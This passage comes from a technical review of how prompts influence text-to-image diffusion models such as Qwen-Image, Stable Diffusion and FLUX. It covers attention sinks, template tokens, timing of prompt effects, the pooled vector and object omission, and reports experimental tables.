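These figures describe only attention. To find out what the tokens do, the team first altered the vectors that leave the text encoder. They averaged the template vectors over 100 prompts and replaced the template vectors in 40 other prompts with that average. The new pictures had a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals. A few changed drastically, but guidance mostly restored the intended object. The template tokens therefore contain very little information about the prompt when they enter the diffusion transformer.

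The template tokens seem to acquire some of the prompt's meaning inside the transformer. Li and colleagues next tested a version of Qwen-Image distilled to two steps, running only one step with the prompt "An apple". When they stopped the template tokens from attending to the prompt tokens, the apple stayed. When they stopped the template tokens from attending to the picture patches, the apple disappeared within the first two blocks. They infer that the patches take in the prompt's meaning in the first block, the template tokens get it from the patches in the second, and later patches get it from the template tokens.

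If this is right, a map that covers only the prompt's words misses much of the prompt's influence on the picture. Relevance propagation that stopped at a middle block would assign relevance to tokens that are the same for every prompt.

The evidence that template tokens store the object is less direct. The team ran "An apple" and "A banana" in parallel and copied queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, one attention head at a time. Starting with the heads that attended most to the prompt tokens didn't produce a banana, but starting with those that attended least produced one after about 18% of the 1,440 heads, so attention to the prompt is a poor guide to a head's importance. However, a head that attends little to the prompt tokens may attend mainly to other patches rather than to the template.

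A more specific test copied the queries, keys and values of the template tokens only. The apple broke down after a fraction of the blocks had been replaced. When those of the prompt tokens were copied instead, the apple stayed almost unchanged until nearly all the blocks had been replaced. Neither change produced a banana. The template tokens help to maintain the apple, but they don't determine the object on their own. Li and colleagues accept that the prompt tokens, and especially the picture patches, carry part of the object's meaning.

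Removing heads gives a similarly mixed result. The team switched off 288 heads during the last 80% of the denoising steps and scored the pictures on GenEval:

| Heads removed | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| Those attending most to prompt tokens | 75.5 |
| Those attending most to template tokens | 69.6 |
| Random heads | 51.3 |

Heads that read the template matter more at this stage than heads that read the prompt, but both matter less than heads chosen at random. The random group probably includes many heads that connect patches to one another, since removing even a few of those broke the picture into incoherent pieces. The test removed no heads during the first 20% of steps, so it can't show that reading the prompt is unimportant then.

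### Why removing sinks can be harmless in another model

These results seem to conflict with those for Stable Diffusion 3, where Wu and Summa suppressed the most-attended tokens without lowering text alignment. This may be because the tokens differ. Stable Diffusion 3 uses CLIP and T5 encoders and has no chat template.

Attention sinks may also have more than one function. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a diffusion transformer trained with extra tokens for the condition. Some of these tokens came to encode global information about the picture, while others became sinks with unusually large vectors. Several text tokens in larger text-to-image models also had unusually large vectors. The paper suggests these text tokens may act as registers, which the network uses as working storage. Removing a token that stores information about the object should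 change the picture more than removing one that only absorbs spare attention.

The depth of the intervention could also matter. Wu and Summa mostly blocked sinks in a middle layer. In Qwen-Image, swapping heads in the first ten blocks turned the apple into a banana, while swapping them in the forty middle blocks left the apple almost unchanged. If Stable Diffusion 3 also determines the object in its early layers, blocking a sink in a middle layer would be too late to remove the object.

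The interventions also differ. Blocking attention to a token in one layer leaves its vector in place, so the next layer can still use it. Copying in vectors from a banana run changes the token's content across many blocks, and wrong content may do more damage than missing content. Wu and Summa averaged their scores over hundreds of prompts, while the apple tests show a few examples in detail.

The two sets of results are compatible, but these explanations remain untested. A direct test would stop the patches from attending to the template tokens in every block of Qwen-Image, do the same for an equal number of prompt tokens, and compare the GenEval scores.

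### Attention without content in Stable Diffusion 1.5

An earlier study gives a clearer case of an attention sink with no prompt content. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* that the marker at the start of the prompt received more than 90% of cross-attention in Stable Diffusion 1.5. CLIP reads from left to right, so this marker's vector can't contain information about the words that follow. When the team filled every position with that vector, the pictures were unrelated to the prompt.

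This may explain why Wu and Summa also found no loss of alignment when they blocked the top sink in the cross-attention of SDXL's middle block. SDXL uses CLIP-type encoders too, and if its top sink is the opening marker, blocking it removes no words.

The end-of-text marker is the opposite case. It comes last, so its vector can summarise the whole prompt, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 repeats it to fill the unused positions. Yi and colleagues took 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "A blue bird" and "A brown chair", and swapped their end markers. They scored each picture against both prompts with a model that answers questions about pictures. They also repeated the experiment with only the keys or only the values swapped:

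| Swapped part of the end markers | Match with the prompt that supplied the words | Match with the prompt that supplied the end markers |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Values only | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Keys and values | 0.33 | 0.44 |

When the team swapped both, the picture followed the end markers more than the words, partly because there are so many end markers. When the team repeated the words, leaving room for fewer end markers, the pictures followed the words more closely.

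Swapping only the values changed the picture far more than swapping only the keys, but DAAM's attention maps leave out the values.

### When the prompt has its effect

Yi and colleagues also tested when the prompt matters during generation. They dropped the prompt for the final steps of a 50-step run by switching to the unconditional prediction, then compared the picture with one generated using the prompt throughout. The table gives the similarity of the two pictures' CLIP features, where 1 means no difference. PixArt-Alpha is an early diffusion transformer for text-to-image generation.

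| Steps without the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PixArt-Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Last 10 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Last 20 | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| Last 30 | 0.971 | 0.744 |
| Last 40 | 0.838 | 0.643 |
| All 50 | 0.539 | 0.522 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the prompt for only the first 20 steps was nearly enough. PixArt-Alpha needed the prompt for longer, but the sampler also made a difference. When the prompt was removed for the last 60% of the run, switching to a 25-step sampler (15 steps without the prompt) raised the similarity from 0.744 to 0.911.

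Yi and colleagues' explanation is that denoising recovers broad shapes before fine detail. Noise overwhelms fine detail first and broad shapes last, so the generator can restore the shapes first. Once the shapes match the prompt, the conditional and unconditional predictions differ less, and less remains for the prompt to change.

Later interventions on other models also suggest that the inputs have most of their effect in the early steps. *Scale Your Instructions* (2025) studied a generator that takes both text and pictures as input, and found that replacing the entire input with a blank after step 20 of 50 barely changed the result. *DifFRACT* (2026) identified the internal text features for "cat" in FLUX schnell, which generates in four steps. Suppressing them during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.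 The paper's maps of connections between features suggest that the prompt stays influential for longer in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

*CAST* (2026) gives figures for newer models, based only on observation. At every step, it uses CLIP to compare the network's current estimate of the finished picture with the prompt. The similarity levels off about 11% of the way through generation in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2. This shows when the main content becomes recognisable, but the prompt could still affect details after that, since CLIP similarity isn't sensitive to all of them.

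A low score for "hat" late in the run is therefore no evidence that the word was unimportant.

### The pooled vector

Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, measured the effect of the pooled prompt vector, which attention maps leave out, by setting it to zero. They used 1,000 short prompts of 10 tokens and 1,000 long ones of 77, and compared this with removing the token vectors from the main text encoder. The scores come from ImageReward, a network trained to predict human preferences:

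| Generator and prompts | Both present | Without the pooled vector | Without the token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX schnell, short | 6.2 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| FLUX schnell, long | 10.3 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| HiDream-Fast, short | 7.9 | 8.1 | −21.5 |
| HiDream-Fast, long | 12.8 | 13.0 | −20.8 |

The pooled vector matters in FLUX schnell when the prompt is short. With long prompts, removing it hardly changed the pictures, according to a measure of visible difference. HiDream-Fast's scores didn't depend on the vector at either prompt length.

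These results can be used to test a relevance rule. The equal-split rule assigns most of each attention branch's relevance to the scale and gate, regardless of the prompt. If the pooled prompt's share of this relevance were still large for a 77-token prompt in FLUX schnell, that share would contradict the result of the removal test.

A vector with little normal effect can still steer the picture when amplified. Starodubcev and colleagues replaced the combined vector $y(p,t)$, computed from the prompt $p$ and step $t$, with

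$$\hat y = y(p,t) + w\,\bigl(y(p_+,t) - y(p_-,t)\bigr)$$

where $p_+$ describes the desired result, $p_-$ describes something to avoid, and $w$ sets the strength. To correct the number of objects, $p_+$ states the number and the object. FLUX schnell's GenEval score for counting rose from 56 to 65, its colour score from 79 to 86 and its position score from 25 to 30. This measures what the route can do when pushed, which can be much more than it contributes to an ordinary picture.

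The experiment also shows that the pooled vector can alter an attention map. When the team used this method to correct badly drawn hands, attention shifted towards "hands" and related words. Someone looking only at the map would attribute the correction to those words, although it began with the pooled vector.

### Objects that never appear

Attention maps are least helpful when the generator leaves an object out, as with the missing frog. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of omission in the text tokens instead. They gave FLUX.1-Dev prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book" and recorded the key vectors for each object's token during generation. For each attention head, they trained a linear classifier to predict from those vectors whether the object would appear in the final picture.

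In the early blocks, the classifiers did little better than chance. In the middle blocks, the best reached 91.0% accuracy, and 300 of the 1,368 heads exceeded 80%, probably because the text tokens had by then taken in information from the patches. In one example, the predicted probability for "book" began to rise at the fourth step, when a book became visible in the network's estimate of the picture, and the probability for "car" rose one step later.

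A classifier can show that the information is present without showing that the generator uses it. To test that, Baek and colleagues computed the average difference between keys for missing and present objects, and added it to the object's key:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[k \mid \text{missing}] - \mathbb{E}[k \mid \text{present}], \qquad k \leftarrow k + \alpha\sigma\,\frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

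Here $k$ is the key vector in one head, $\sigma$ is the typical spread of keys in that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Pushing the key towards "missing" may seem backwards, but it made the generator more likely to draw the object. The table shows accuracy on prompts with two to six objects, with two other directions as controls:

| Objects in the prompt | No change | Towards "missing" | Towards "present" | Random direction |
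|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Reversing the direction made omissions much more common, which is good evidence that the direction affects whether objects appear. But with six objects, a random push produced more than half of the improvement, so some of the gain doesn't depend on the learned direction.

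The choice of token matters too. Baek and colleagues regenerated 100 pictures that were each missing an object. The missing object appeared in 70% of cases when they applied the change to its token, compared with 14% when they applied it to the tokens of objects already in the picture. The method sometimes adds extra copies of the object.

Most of the benefit came from the early steps. Applying the change for only the first 5 of 30 steps raised two-object accuracy from 0.82 to 0.88. Applying it for the first 15 raised accuracy to 0.92, and continuing longer added nothing. However, FLUX removes noise slowly at first, and after 15 steps the noise level had fallen only from 1.00 to 0.78. Comparing when prompts matter in different generators therefore requires the noise level as well as the step number.

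An omission can also begin before the diffusion network runs. When *Follow the Flow* found no single token that could produce an item, pictures made with all of the item's tokens also lacked it in 88% of cases. The team then had T5 describe the neglected items from their encoded vectors. The description was correct for 67% of them, including "tuba", so the diffusion network probably failed to draw items that the encoder had represented properly. For the other 33%, the description was wrong or incomplete, which points to the encoder. The missing word could have a relevance score close to zero in both cases, so finding the cause requires a separate test of the encoder.
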